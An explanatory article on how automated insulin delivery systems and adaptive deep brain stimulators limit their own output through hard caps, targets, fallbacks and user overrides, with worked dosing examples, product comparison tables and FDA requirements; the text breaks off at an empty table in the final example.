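# Limits, fail-safes and user override in automated insulin delivery and adaptive brain stimulation

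## What do these devices do, and which decisions do they make alone?

Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems treat diabetes, and adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS) systems treat Parkinson's disease. Both measure a signal from the patient's body, calculate a response, deliver it and repeat, day and night, without anyone approving the individual doses or pulses. Engineers call this a closed loop because the body's response to each delivery shows up in the next measurement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen and machines that adjust anesthesia. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides every such device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the drug or energy. The basic hazard is that the actuator delivers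 too much or too little. The severity of each error and how quickly it causes harm explain much about the limits engineers have put on these devices.

### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin is the hormone that lets cells take up glucose, or sugar, from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so patients must take it for life. More than nine million people have the disease, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023).

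A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin steadily all day and a surge at meals, and treatment copies this pattern. Basal insulin is the slow background supply. A bolus is a single larger dose, usually for a meal or to correct a high glucose reading. A fixed schedule of doses works badly because the body's insulin needs vary so much. Thabit and Hovorka (2016), in *Coming of age*, put the daily variation at anywhere from one-third to threefold.

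Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low glucose, which clinicians usually define as 70 mg/dL or lower. The brain depends on glucose, so a severe low can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and sometimes death. This can happen within hours of one excessive dose, possibly during sleep. Too little insulin causes hyperglycemia, or high glucose, and most of the resulting damage (to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels) builds up over years.

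A somewhat low insulin dose does harm slowly, but a pump that stops unnoticed can cause diabetic ketoacidosis within hours, since pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in reserve. In this condition, a person with almost no insulin burns fat for fuel and accumulates acids called ketones, which can also be fatal. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* (Anandhakrishnan and Hussain, 2024) reports that ketoacidosis after pump failure was not uncommon with the early commercial pumps, which had few safety alarms.

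The other difficulty is delay, because insulin delivered under the skin has to seep into the bloodstream. Even rapid-acting kinds take roughly a quarter of an hour to begin working, an hour or more to peak and several hours to finish. Clinicians use the term insulin on board (IOB) for insulin that has been delivered but has not finished acting. They estimate its effect using the insulin sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit is expected to lower a given person's glucose.

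Suppose, for illustration, that glucose is 200 mg/dL, two units of insulin are on board, and the sensitivity factor is 40 mg/dL per unit. Without another dose, the insulin on board will lower glucose by 2 × 40 = 80 mg/dL, to about 120. A controller that responded only to the reading of 200 would add insulin now and more five minutes later, when the reading had barely changed. Glucose would then fall too low an hour or two later, when the pump could stop delivery but could not remove insulin it had already delivered.

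### Parkinson's disease and the brain signal

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys nerve cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Patients become slow and stiff, and many have tremor and trouble with walking and balance. The standard drug, levodopa, restores some of the dopamine, but each dose wears off, and symptoms can return before the next one. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, these "off" periods can begin within two years of starting treatment, and about 40% of patients develop involuntary movements called dyskinesias after four to six years.

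Deep brain stimulation is a surgical option for patients whose drugs no longer control their symptoms well. A surgeon places thin electrodes in one of two brain regions that help control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. In continuous deep brain stimulation (cDBS), the stimulator delivers pulses at a fixed setting around the clock, whether the patient is asleep, is walking or took their last pill an hour ago. In an interview with Hannon (2026), *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson’s*, the Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart, who led the development of the adaptive version, compares this to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever measuring blood pressure.

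The same electrodes can also record the local field potential (LFP), the summed electrical activity of nearby neurons. In many people with Parkinson's, the LFP contains a strong rhythm in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. This rhythm tends to be strong when medication has worn off and to weaken when a drug or stimulation takes effect, so it is a usable proxy for the patient's need. But the device is regulating a brain rhythm rather than the tremor the patient cares about. Insulin systems have a milder form of the same problem, because their sensors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin rather than in the blood.

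Too much stimulation can cause involuntary movements, slurred speech, tingling or loss of balance, and too little lets slowness, stiffness and tremor return. The FDA summary lists all of these as possible adverse effects, along with depression and other mood changes, which a patient may not connect with the device. A fall can be serious, but a wrong stimulation level seldom threatens life within hours, as an insulin overdose can. The stimulator can also reduce the current immediately.

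### The two loops, step by step

In an AID system the sensor sits under the skin and sends a glucose reading by radio to an algorithm, which runs on the pump or on a phone. The algorithm compares the reading with a target and works out whether to give more insulin, less or none. Lakshman and colleagues describe three ways of doing this:

- A proportional-integral-derivative controller adds up three terms: how far glucose is from the target, how much deviation has accumulated over time, and how fast glucose is changing.
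- A model predictive controller forecasts glucose from recent readings and recent insulin, allowing for slow absorption, and picks the delivery that gives the best forecast.
- A fuzzy logic controller applies rules that imitate the reasoning of experienced diabetes clinicians.

The pump then delivers the calculated amount, and the cycle repeats every 5 to 12 minutes, depending on the system. This amounts to 120 to 288 cycles a day, about a third of them while the user is asleep. Asking the user to approve each dose would defeat the purpose of automating delivery.

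The brain stimulation loop is simpler. The stimulator measures the strength of the local field potential within a band between 8 and 30 cycles per second and compares it with one or two thresholds that a clinician has chosen for the patient. With two thresholds, the current rises when the signal is above the upper one, falls when it is below the lower one, and otherwise stays the same. With one threshold, the current rises when the signal is above it and falls when the signal is below it, and this mode usually reacts faster. In both modes, the algorithm controls only the amplitude of the pulses. The clinician chooses their rate, their width and the electrode contacts that deliver them.

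This second loop does not use a forecast. It can work without one largely because stimulation acts quickly and leaves no effect still to come, whereas an insulin controller has to account for doses given hours ago.

### How much the machines took over, and when

In the early 1960s, Arnold Kadish built an automatic insulin device the size of an army backpack. It measured glucose in a vein and switched between two pumps, one to lower glucose and one to raise it. A bedside machine called the Biostator followed in the 1970s but was used only in hospitals. Both worked directly on the bloodstream, where insulin acts fast. Wearable systems had to measure glucose and deliver insulin in the tissue under the skin instead, which introduced a delay.

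In 2009 the diabetes charity JDRF proposed a roadmap with six stages of automation. Products then reached patients roughly in order of danger, from least to most, starting with systems that could only withhold insulin automatically. Medtronic's MiniMed Paradigm Veo, on sale in Europe from 2009, stopped the pump when glucose fell below a preset threshold, and *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* notes that it did so without confirmation from the user. A comparable American model, the 530G, followed in 2013. From 2015 the MiniMed 640G suspended delivery when its algorithm predicted low glucose. If such a system stops the pump wrongly, the user usually spends some extra time with high glucose, and Lakshman and colleagues report that predictive suspension increased high glucose in one group of children.

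The next stage, hybrid closed loop, let software add insulin. On 28 September 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, which Medtronic (2016) announced as the first such system approved anywhere. It adjusted basal insulin up or down every five minutes, but the user still had to request insulin for meals because of the same delay. Food raises glucose faster than insulin given in response can lower it, so the meal dose works best when someone announces the meal. Later hybrids automated more. Tandem's Control-IQ, authorized in the United States in December 2019, was the first to give correction boluses automatically, according to Citeline's *Tandem Wins FDA Clearance On First Stand-Alone Glycemic Controller*. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start, and users describe the carbohydrate in a meal as small, medium or large.

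A hybrid system user in 2026 therefore leaves background insulin, and often correction doses, to the device. The user still handles meals, replaces sensors and catheters, and treats any high or low blood sugar that the system fails to prevent. NIDDK's *Artificial Pancreas*, a patient guide from the US government's diabetes institute, warns that these systems are not completely "hands off".

Fully closed-loop systems don't require users to announce meals or exercise. The British company CamDiab received European approval for its algorithm in January 2026 and called it the first commercial one of this kind in *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026). The algorithm reached the market in March as a mode that users of an existing app can switch on. The French company Diabeloop also announced FDA clearance in January 2026 for DBLG2, in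 which meal announcements are optional.

Whether either qualifies for the name depends on the definition. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, a competitor, reserves the term for systems that also need no initial settings from a clinician. A new roadmap from JDRF, now called Breakthrough T1D, adds a performance test. According to Isaacs's (2026) summary in *Diabetes Dialogue*, even the lowest class must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. The minimal definition, which requires only that the system work without announcements, is the easiest to apply across products.

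The FDA approved Medtronic's brain stimulator for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002, both times with fixed settings. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health in 2015 identified brain signals that could guide automatic adjustment, and built a prototype in 2018. Medtronic has sold the adaptive feature in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. The FDA approved it on 20 February 2025.

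### Limits, and who can change them

All of these devices have bounded autonomy, meaning that a controller acts without approval for each action, but within limits it cannot change. A device would not qualify if the user had to approve every adjustment on a phone, or if the controller could change its own maximum.

A hard limit is a maximum or minimum on the controller's output that applies whatever the controller calculates. In aDBS, the clinician sets a maximum current, and the stimulator does not exceed it however strong the beta rhythm grows. Hard limits can also apply to how fast the output changes or to the total delivered over a period. For the total, the FDA suggests counting what the body has received but not yet responded to, which in diabetes is insulin on board.

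A target is the value the controller steers toward. The MiniMed 780G offers a choice of roughly 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. It is normal for glucose to be off target for much of the day, but output beyond a hard limit would be a malfunction.

A fallback is the simpler treatment a device returns to when data are missing or a part fails. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and continues at a predetermined level. An override is a user action that replaces, pauses or redirects the automatic control. Patients with aDBS can pause the adaptive mode from a handheld programmer, and stimulation then reverts to a fixed level the clinician set earlier. The same fixed level could also serve as a fallback, but the pause counts as an override because the patient triggers it.

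Manufacturers set the outermost limits, under regulatory oversight. The Control-IQ software has a built-in limit of one automatic correction bolus an hour. Medtronic shipped its Percept stimulators with the adaptive software installed but disabled, so that after approval clinicians could enable it in patients who had received their implants years earlier.

Within those outer limits, aDBS patients can use their programmer only inside the range the clinician has set. Insulin pump users have more control. A clinician usually recommends the settings, but the user can generally change them, and NIDDK lists adjusting them among the user's ordinary tasks.

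Products also differ in who or what controls the same setting. Active insulin time is the period for which an algorithm counts a dose as still working. When Lakshman and colleagues compared systems in 2023, it was adjustable between two and eight hours on Medtronic's pumps and fixed at five hours on Control-IQ, while the software in CamDiab's and Diabeloop's systems revised it by learning from the user's data. Such learning somewhat complicates the idea of bounded autonomy because, although the learned estimate is not itself a limit, the controller has some influence over its own cap if that cap depends on the estimate.

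Some limits are fixed for everyone. A pump cannot deliver less than zero insulin, so an insulin-only system cannot actively raise glucose, whatever its settings. But people who build their own AID systems from open-source code have the manufacturer's powers as well as the user's, so they can change even the outermost software limit.

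## How do commercial insulin systems limit the dose?

Commercial insulin systems use several limits at once. Some constrain the controller's calculation, and others apply to the calculated dose. Where a limit applies determines which errors it can catch.

### Inside the calculation or after it

Medtronic's algorithms descend from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, whose three terms add up to a rate of insulin delivery:

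rate = P × (glucose − target) + I × (accumulated difference) + D × (speed at which glucose is rising)

P, I and D are constants that set how much each term counts. Nothing in the formula keeps the result within a safe range, so engineers add a limit after it, called a clamp. The software lowers any result above the maximum to the maximum and replaces any negative result with zero. The clamp works whatever made the result too large, including a mistake in the formula.

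While a clamp holds delivery down, glucose stays high for longer and the accumulated difference keeps growing. Once glucose comes down, the accumulated difference can keep the calculated dose high after the need has passed. Engineers call this side effect windup, and one common remedy is to freeze the accumulated difference whenever the clamp is active.

A model predictive controller, the type used in Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX, instead searches possible insulin schedules for the one that keeps forecast glucose closest to the target. Each schedule must meet limits such as "never more than three units an hour" or "forecast glucose never below 70 mg/dL". The controller delivers only the first step of the best schedule, then searches again at the next reading. Because the search accounts for the maximum rate, the controller can raise delivery earlier when that limit would prevent it from catching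 up later.

The maximum rate in that example is more dependable than the condition on forecast glucose, because it holds even if everything else in the calculation is wrong. The glucose condition depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the sensor reads 70 mg/dL too high, every forecast starts 70 mg/dL too high, and a schedule can satisfy the condition but still cause low blood glucose. Forecast periods also differ widely between products. A comparison of current products by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, lists 30 minutes for Tandem's Control-IQ, 60 minutes for Omnipod 5 and six hours for the twiist, a newer pump that runs an algorithm called Loop.

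Rule-based control, which includes fuzzy logic, specifies a response to each situation in advance, so the limit can be part of the rule. Whatever mathematics produces its forecast, Control-IQ's behavior fits this description well. A quick-reference guide from Tandem Diabetes Care sets it out as a ladder:

- If forecast glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the pump stops basal insulin.
- From 70 to 112.5, it reduces basal insulin.
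- From 112.5 to 160, it delivers the programmed rate.
- Above 160, it increases basal insulin.
- Above 180, it can also deliver a correction bolus.

### Limits on rate, size and timing

The outermost limit is the most insulin the pump can deliver. The American Diabetes Association's *Tandem Mobi System* lists maximums for one current pump of 15 units an hour for basal insulin and 25 units for a bolus. These maximums give most users little protection because they have to suit the people who need the most insulin. Control-IQ+, the current version of Tandem's algorithm, accepts users who need 5 to 200 units a day, according to the summary Tandem filed with the FDA (2026). For someone who needs 5 units a day, one hour at the maximum basal rate would deliver three days' insulin. To protect an individual user, a limit therefore has to scale with that user's insulin needs.

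The algorithm in Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump made by Insulet, can deliver insulin at up to four times an "adaptive" basal rate, which it calculates from the user's total daily insulin. The limit is lower for the first Pod (Insulet's name for its disposable pumps) because the algorithm has no history to work from. Insulet's *The Omnipod® 5 algorithm* states that the fourfold limit applies after 48 hours of wear and the first Pod change.

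From then on, the algorithm updates the adaptive rate at every Pod change, using the insulin the user received. The maximum is a multiple of this rate that the controller cannot change, so if the rate rises from 0.8 to 1.0 units an hour, the maximum rises from 3.2 to 4.0. The controller's past output therefore influences its own maximum. This loosens the bounds somewhat, although the drift is slow and the user's meal boluses also count toward the insulin total.

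The maximum basal setting has different effects in different systems. Insulet states that changing Max Basal on the Omnipod 5 after start-up has no effect on the algorithm. On the twiist, the user programs the maximum basal rate, which is the ceiling on automatic delivery. In Control-IQ+, the basal limits depend on the correction factor (Tandem's name for the insulin sensitivity factor), so a user who changes the factor to get larger corrections also changes the limits on basal insulin.

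Automatic correction boluses need their own limits because a bolus puts more insulin under the skin at once. When forecast glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, Control-IQ+ calculates the bolus that would bring it to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of that amount, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026). It gives no automatic correction within 60 minutes of another bolus, even one the user canceled, and none in sleep mode. According to a patient guide from Cambridge University Hospitals, the correction comes only after basal delivery has reached its maximum, and the calculation accounts for insulin on board.

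The MiniMed 780G can correct as often as every five minutes while glucose is above 120 mg/dL, and so can the iLet when glucose is above its target. Frequent corrections need not be riskier than hourly ones, provided the algorithm subtracts each dose from the next. But this protection relies on an estimate of insulin on board, which can be wrong, while an hourly limit relies only on the time since the last correction. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for the 780G reproduces a boxed warning from the pump's labeling that the pump does not count insulin the user injects by syringe or pen. Someone who turns on the automatic mode too soon after an injection may get too much insulin.

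A minimum target restricts the user more than the controller. Users cannot set a 780G's target below 100 mg/dL. The twiist allows a correction range that starts at 87 mg/dL, or at 67 mg/dL for up to an hour before a meal. Control-IQ+ has a fixed range for each of its three modes. The FDA cleared those ranges for use in pregnancy in April 2026, although the supporting trial measured success as glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL.

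Omnipod 5's lowest target used to be 110 mg/dL. The FDA (2025) cleared a version with a 100 mg/dL option in December 2025, and Fierce Biotech reported its American launch the following June. Insulet supported the change with a simulated trial, in which simulated results at the new target were no worse than real users' results at the old one, within a margin set for the study. This is a reasonable basis for lowering the target by 10 mg/dL, but it relies heavily on the simulator because the comparison included no real users at the new target.

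Suspension stops insulin delivery when the software forecasts a low. AID systems do this as part of normal control, but Medtronic also supplies a separate algorithm for people who use its pump in manual mode, described in the company's June 2026 filing with the FDA (2026). The user chooses a threshold between 50 and 90 mg/dL, and the pump can pause when glucose reaches it or, in another setting, when a 30-minute forecast predicts a low. A pause lasts from 30 minutes to two hours, and delivery then resumes automatically. The two-hour maximum guards against withholding insulin for so long that ketones build up.

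Some systems also restrict how long the controller may stay at its maximum or minimum delivery rate. If glucose does not fall as expected after hours at the maximum, that suggests a fault, such as a sensor that reads too high or a leaking catheter. After a set period at either limit, the 780G switches to a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persists, it returns the user to manual mode.

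By contrast, Insulet's updated Omnipod 5 algorithm, launched in June 2026, no longer forces a break from automatic mode if users acknowledge the alert for prolonged maximum delivery. The alert still prompts them to check the sensor and look for a cause. The change avoids interrupting automatic treatment for people who really do have high glucose, but it relies more on users to do the check.

The table compares six systems, using data mostly from the ADCES comparison and the manufacturers' FDA filings. The entry for CamAPS FX is incomplete. CamDiab filed a statement instead of a summary for the app's 2024 clearance (*K232603 CamAPS FX*), which is probably why the FDA's file has no public list of its settings. Innolitics, a consultancy that catalogs FDA clearances, describes CamAPS FX as an app that automates basal insulin and leaves meal boluses to the user.

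| System | Glucose target (mg/dL) | Automatic correction boluses | Settings the user can change that affect automatic dosing | What the user cannot change in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ | Fixed ranges: 112.5–160 normally, 112.5–120 in sleep mode, 140–160 in exercise mode | 60% of the full dose, at most once an hour; none in sleep mode | Basal rates, correction factor, mode | The range for each mode; active insulin time |
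| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120; temporary target of 150 | Up to every 5 minutes above 120; user can turn them off | Target, active insulin time | Basal rates; correction factor |
| Omnipod 5 | 100 to 150 in steps of 10 (100 in the US only) | None; raises basal up to 4 times the adaptive rate | Target | The adaptive basal rate and its maximum |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | Up to every 5 minutes above target | Target | Almost everything else; no manual boluses |
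| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180 | None; raises basal up to the programmed maximum | Basal rates, maximum basal rate, target range | Active insulin time |
| CamAPS FX | Not in the public FDA file | None described; adjusts basal | Not in the public FDA file | Active insulin time, which the software learns |

The iLet gives its user the fewest settings, and the twiist gives the most control over the dose limit. Neither choice is obviously safer, because having fewer settings gives users fewer chances to enter a wrong value but also fewer ways to correct a built-in value that suits them poorly.

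### Capping insulin on board

A maximum basal rate limits how fast insulin is delivered but does not directly limit how much accumulates, so a moderately high rate that continues for hours can leave a dangerous amount still to act. Commercial systems usually deal with this by subtracting insulin on board when they calculate a correction. Researchers have also tried capping total insulin on board.

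The SAFE layer ("safety auxiliary feedback element") is a well-documented example, though it comes from academic research in Spain and Argentina and is not one of the commercial designs in the table. How high to set the ceiling was an open question, and Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) proposed a method in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*.

The system has two loops. The inner loop is a PID controller without the integral term. It works alongside the patient's usual basal insulin and meal boluses, and reduces the dose when estimated insulin in the blood is high. The outer loop, the SAFE layer, estimates insulin on board with a simple model in which insulin passes through two compartments under the skin. It then projects that estimate ten minutes ahead at its current rate of change and compares the result with the cap.

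If the projected amount exceeds the cap, the outer loop raises the inner controller's glucose target by 350 mg/dL from its normal 100 mg/dL. A filter spreads the change over several minutes. The inner controller then calculates much less insulin, often none. The target returns to normal once insulin on board falls back under the cap. Because the layer changes only the target, engineers can leave the inner controller's formula alone, and Bertachi and colleagues point out that the layer could be added to any type of algorithm.

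The cap limits what the controller adds to the user's dose, but does not block meal boluses. A large bolus raises insulin on board above the cap, and the layer then stops other delivery, for about 90 minutes after a 60-gram meal.

The cap must be high enough to allow useful corrections but low enough to take effect at times other than after meals. An earlier clinical trial in 20 adults used a single cap for each person, calculated for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. The system reduced time with high glucose without increasing the risk of low glucose. But a cap calculated for a meal is too high while the person is asleep.

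Bertachi and colleagues therefore tied the cap to the patient's basal insulin. A person on a steady basal rate always has some insulin on board, and in their model the amount is:

basal insulin on board = 2 × basal rate ÷ (60 × 0.013)

The basal rate is in units per hour, dividing by 60 converts it to units per minute, and 0.013 per minute is the rate at which insulin moves through each compartment. At a basal rate of one unit per hour, the result is about 2.56 units. The cap is 1.3 times this amount during the day (3.33 units) and 1.1 times between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. (2.82 units).

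The algorithm can raise the cap after the user announces a meal. It first waits 1.5 minutes for each gram of carbohydrate. If glucose is still above 150 mg/dL, it raises the cap to the amount of insulin on board at that point, provided that amount exceeds the usual cap. The cap returns to normal when glucose falls below 140 mg/dL.

The team tested this on a standard computer simulator of adults with type 1 diabetes. The most realistic scenario lasted 14 days, with three meals a day, carbohydrate estimates off by up to 15%, and insulin sensitivity that varied through the day. They counted an episode of hypoglycemia whenever glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes. Across the simulated group, the controller without a cap caused 123 episodes. The fixed cap reduced this to eight, the basal cap without the meal exception to four, and the full method to three, all of which came from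 meal boluses.

Most of the gain came from having a cap at all, and the tuning contributed much less. The comparison probably also overstates the cap's benefit, because the 123 episodes came from an aggressive controller with its main restraint removed. A manufacturer that had to do without a cap would make the controller more cautious in other ways. The simulated patients also announced every meal, which real patients do not.

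In the simulation, the full method also raised median daytime glucose to 140 mg/dL, from 117 without a cap, and time above 180 mg/dL to about 8%, from 5%. Total time between 70 and 180 hardly changed, because time above 180 increased about as much as time below 70 decreased.

### A false reading, worked through

Suppose a person has a basal rate of one unit an hour and an insulin sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. It is daytime, and they have not eaten for hours. Their true glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 220. If the controller used that reading to correct to 110, it would give (220 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2.75 extra units. That would lower true glucose by 110 mg/dL, to a dangerously low 40.

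Control-IQ's 60% rule would reduce the bolus to 1.65 units. Bertachi and colleagues' cap would at first allow only 0.77 extra units, because the daytime limit is 3.33 units and the person already has 2.56 on board from basal insulin. The table shows where glucose would settle after that single dose if the reading is false and if it is correct.

| Limit | Extra insulin (units) | Final glucose if the true value is 150 | Final glucose if the true value is 220 |
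|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 40 | 110 |
| 60% rule | 1.65 | 84 | 154 |
| Cap on insulin on board | 0.77 | 119 | 189 |

Neither limit detects that the reading is false. Both protect the person by reducing the insulin dose for any reading of 220, so people whose glucose really is 220 wait longer for a full correction.

The 60% rule lets the software give another correction an hour later if the forecast still exceeds 180. Under the cap, once the insulin in the body reaches the limit, the pump can add more only as fast as the body absorbs it. That is about 1.3 units an hour, or 0.3 more than the usual basal rate. At 0.3 extra units an hour, delivering the remaining 1.98 units would take more than six hours. The method therefore needs a higher cap after meals, when real highs are common.

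Slow corrections also tempt users to get around the limit. The easiest way is to request a meal bolus, because the device can't check whether the user is eating. ADCES warns 780G users against entering "fake carbs" to get more insulin and tells iLet users not to announce meals to bring down high glucose. It says both practices raise the risk of hypoglycemia. A cap that is too tight can therefore shift insulin delivery from automated corrections, which the system limits, to meal boluses, which depend on users reporting food honestly.

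### Testing the limits on people

Simulations cannot establish how a limit on insulin delivery performs in a person who is exercising while the sensor misreads. In *Exploration of the Performance of a Hybrid Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, De Bock, Dart and colleagues (2017) tested Medtronic's 670G, whose algorithm included such a limit, in eight people with type 1 diabetes. The participants exercised moderately, which tends to lower glucose. The researchers also tested the system with a sensor that read too high, which leads the algorithm to give more insulin than the person needs.

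No participants had hypoglycemia overnight or from exercise while the closed loop was delivering insulin. Some had episodes during the day, all of which De Bock and colleagues attributed to meal boluses in people whose settings gave more insulin per gram of carbohydrate.

The result is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group using the same algorithm without its limit, so it cannot show that the limit prevented the lows. Eight people are also too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If one person in five would have a low under these conditions, a group of eight would still have no lows about 17% of the time.

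The pattern of the remaining lows is more persuasive than their number, because they came from meal boluses in both the Spanish team's simulation and this small clinical study, which used different algorithms. Limits on automatic delivery do not restrict a dose that the user requests based on a wrong carbohydrate count or a badly chosen setting. Some newer products also restrict user-requested boluses. The 780G adjusts the recommended bolus for current glucose and insulin on board, and the user cannot change the result in automatic mode.

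### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

An interoperable automated glycemic controller is software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and sends commands to a connected pump. The sensor and pump can come from other companies. The FDA set the conditions for this software when it authorized Control-IQ, and its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added them to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

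The rule sets no maximum dose, cap on insulin on board or minimum glucose target. Manufacturers choose their own limits and must show the FDA that the product is safe with them, which is why the systems in the table can differ so much.

Companies must provide clinical data that represent the people who will use the device and the situations they will face. They must also run a human factors study to test whether intended users can operate the device safely. The FDA requires a traceability analysis, which links every hazard to the measure that controls it and shows that the company validated each measure in the final product. For a sensor that reads too high, the measures might include the 60% rule and the hourly limit. The company must also document how its safety measures affect the device's essential performance, including the slower correction of real highs.

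Many of the other requirements concern connections. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must record its commands, confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so investigators can later work out which part failed. Unless the FDA agrees to an alternative, it may take readings only from glucose sensors cleared under the agency's separate standard for integrated monitors. This rule is aimed at preventing false readings at the sensor, and leaves the dose limits to deal with the errors that remain.

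The manufacturer must state on the label how often severe hypoglycemia and diabetic ketoacidosis occurred in its study. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also keep collecting data after the product goes on sale, to look for harms too rare to appear in a trial. In 2019, MobiHealthNews quoted the FDA's warning that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation, and command" could still occur in a system the agency had assessed.

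The rule also made later products easier to clear. A new controller generally has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the company does not have to make the case for safety from scratch. The FDA (2026) cleared Insulet's next version, the Omnipod 6 algorithm, eight weeks after receiving the application. Medtronic's July 2026 clearance for the 780G algorithm included a predetermined change control plan. Medtronic can make the changes described in that plan without seeking clearance again.

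## How is adaptive brain stimulation kept within safe limits?

An adaptive brain stimulator can use simpler limits than an insulin pump because its effects do not accumulate. The main safeguard is the minimum and maximum current set by the clinician, which hold even if the recorded signal is completely wrong. Within that range, the stimulator can still deliver too much or too little current for the patient's state at the time, and can keep doing so for weeks.

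### The two control modes

In both control modes, Medtronic's Percept stimulators compare the strength of the LFP with one or more thresholds set by the clinician. The device measures that strength in a frequency band 5 cycles per second (Hz) wide, centered on a strong rhythm in that patient's recording, and averages it over a short window. If the signal stays beyond a threshold for a period called the onset duration, the device starts to change the current. The ramp duration determines how gradually the current changes.

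*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set up single-threshold mode in ADAPT-PD, the trial on which the FDA based its approval. When the signal stayed above the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, the current rose to its upper limit within 250 milliseconds, and it dropped to its lower limit just as fast when the signal fell below the threshold. The wait before the increase keeps the device from responding to brief bursts of beta activity, which are normal. Only bursts of more than half a second tend to accompany symptoms. After each change, the device ignores the signal for 550 milliseconds by default to avoid reacting to interference from its own adjustment.

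In dual-threshold mode, the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall by default, which suits the slow changes that come with each dose of medication. The current holds steady while the signal is between the two thresholds, so the same signal level can accompany a high or low current, depending on which threshold the signal crossed last.

In single-threshold mode, a signal that crosses the threshold on one side of the brain changes the current on both sides. In dual-threshold mode, the current on each side can adapt independently, or one good signal can control both.

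The table lists the ranges in the FDA summary beside values clinicians have used. The typical current limits come from *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025). Busch, Kaplan and colleagues set up dual-threshold mode in eight patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The other typical values come from ADAPT-PD.

| Setting | Range the software offers | Typical values |
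|---|---|---|
| Sensing band | 8–30 Hz | 5 Hz wide, around the patient's own peak |
| LFP thresholds | 0.55–400 microvolts | Different for every patient |
| Lower and upper current limits | 0–25.5 mA | About 1.7 and 2.3 mA |
| Onset duration, single threshold | 0–30 seconds | 200–500 milliseconds |
| Onset duration, dual threshold | 0–6 minutes | 1.2–2 seconds |
| Ramp durations | 250 milliseconds–30 minutes | Single: 250 milliseconds each way. Dual: 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down |

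### Why the clinician's limits are the real safeguard

The highest current in the range, 25.5 mA, is about eleven times the average upper limit in the Berlin patients. Like the maximum basal rate of an insulin pump, it is too high to protect most patients. The FDA summary therefore requires the clinician to set both limits in either mode, based on what is safe for that patient.

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians set the upper limit by testing the patient off medication and choosing the highest steady current that controlled symptoms with the fewest side effects. They set the lower limit by testing the patient on medication and choosing the lowest steady current that still controlled symptoms.

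The lower limit matters more in brain stimulation than in an insulin pump, which can safely stop for a while and often needs to. Earlier experimental stimulators could also drop to zero. Stanslaski and colleagues report that in at least one study this sometimes left patients with too little stimulation, and their symptoms returned. Their trial therefore kept the current high enough to remain useful.

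Limits set this way may not protect the patient if the controller moves to the wrong end of the range. A current that is comfortable when medication has worn off may cause involuntary movements when medication is working. If a false signal raises the current while medication is working, the upper limit is too high to prevent this. In such cases, Busch and colleagues recommend also testing the upper limit on medication, and raising it only after the device has been seen to adapt properly. In four of their eight patients, testing on medication had produced a lower limit that was too low while the thresholds still needed adjusting, so they advise checking the lower limit off medication.

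The resulting ranges were narrow. Among the Berlin patients who stayed on aDBS, the upper and lower limits were 0.3 to 1 mA apart, with an average of 0.58 mA. For those who kept the same electrode contacts, the lower limit averaged 0.33 mA below their previous constant current, and the upper limit 0.23 mA above it. If the signal had failed completely, the average patient would therefore have received about 16% less current than usual, or 11% more.

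The LFP thresholds determine when the current changes, but even badly chosen thresholds can't push it past the limits. ADAPT-PD clinicians first set them from 30-second recordings in the clinic. The Berlin team mostly used several days of home recordings, placing the lower threshold at the 25th percentile of daytime beta strength and the upper one at the 75th. If the signal kept the same pattern, about a quarter of daytime readings would call for more current, a quarter for less, and the rest for no change.

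### An hour in dual-threshold mode

In an invented example, a clinician has set a patient's current limits to 1.8 and 2.3 mA. The thresholds are 30 and 50 on an arbitrary scale of signal strength. Assuming the default ramps cover the whole range, the current rises by 0.2 mA a minute and falls by 0.1 mA a minute. The patient's last pill is wearing off at 10:00, and they take the next one at 10:15.

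| Time | Brain signal | What the stimulator does | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
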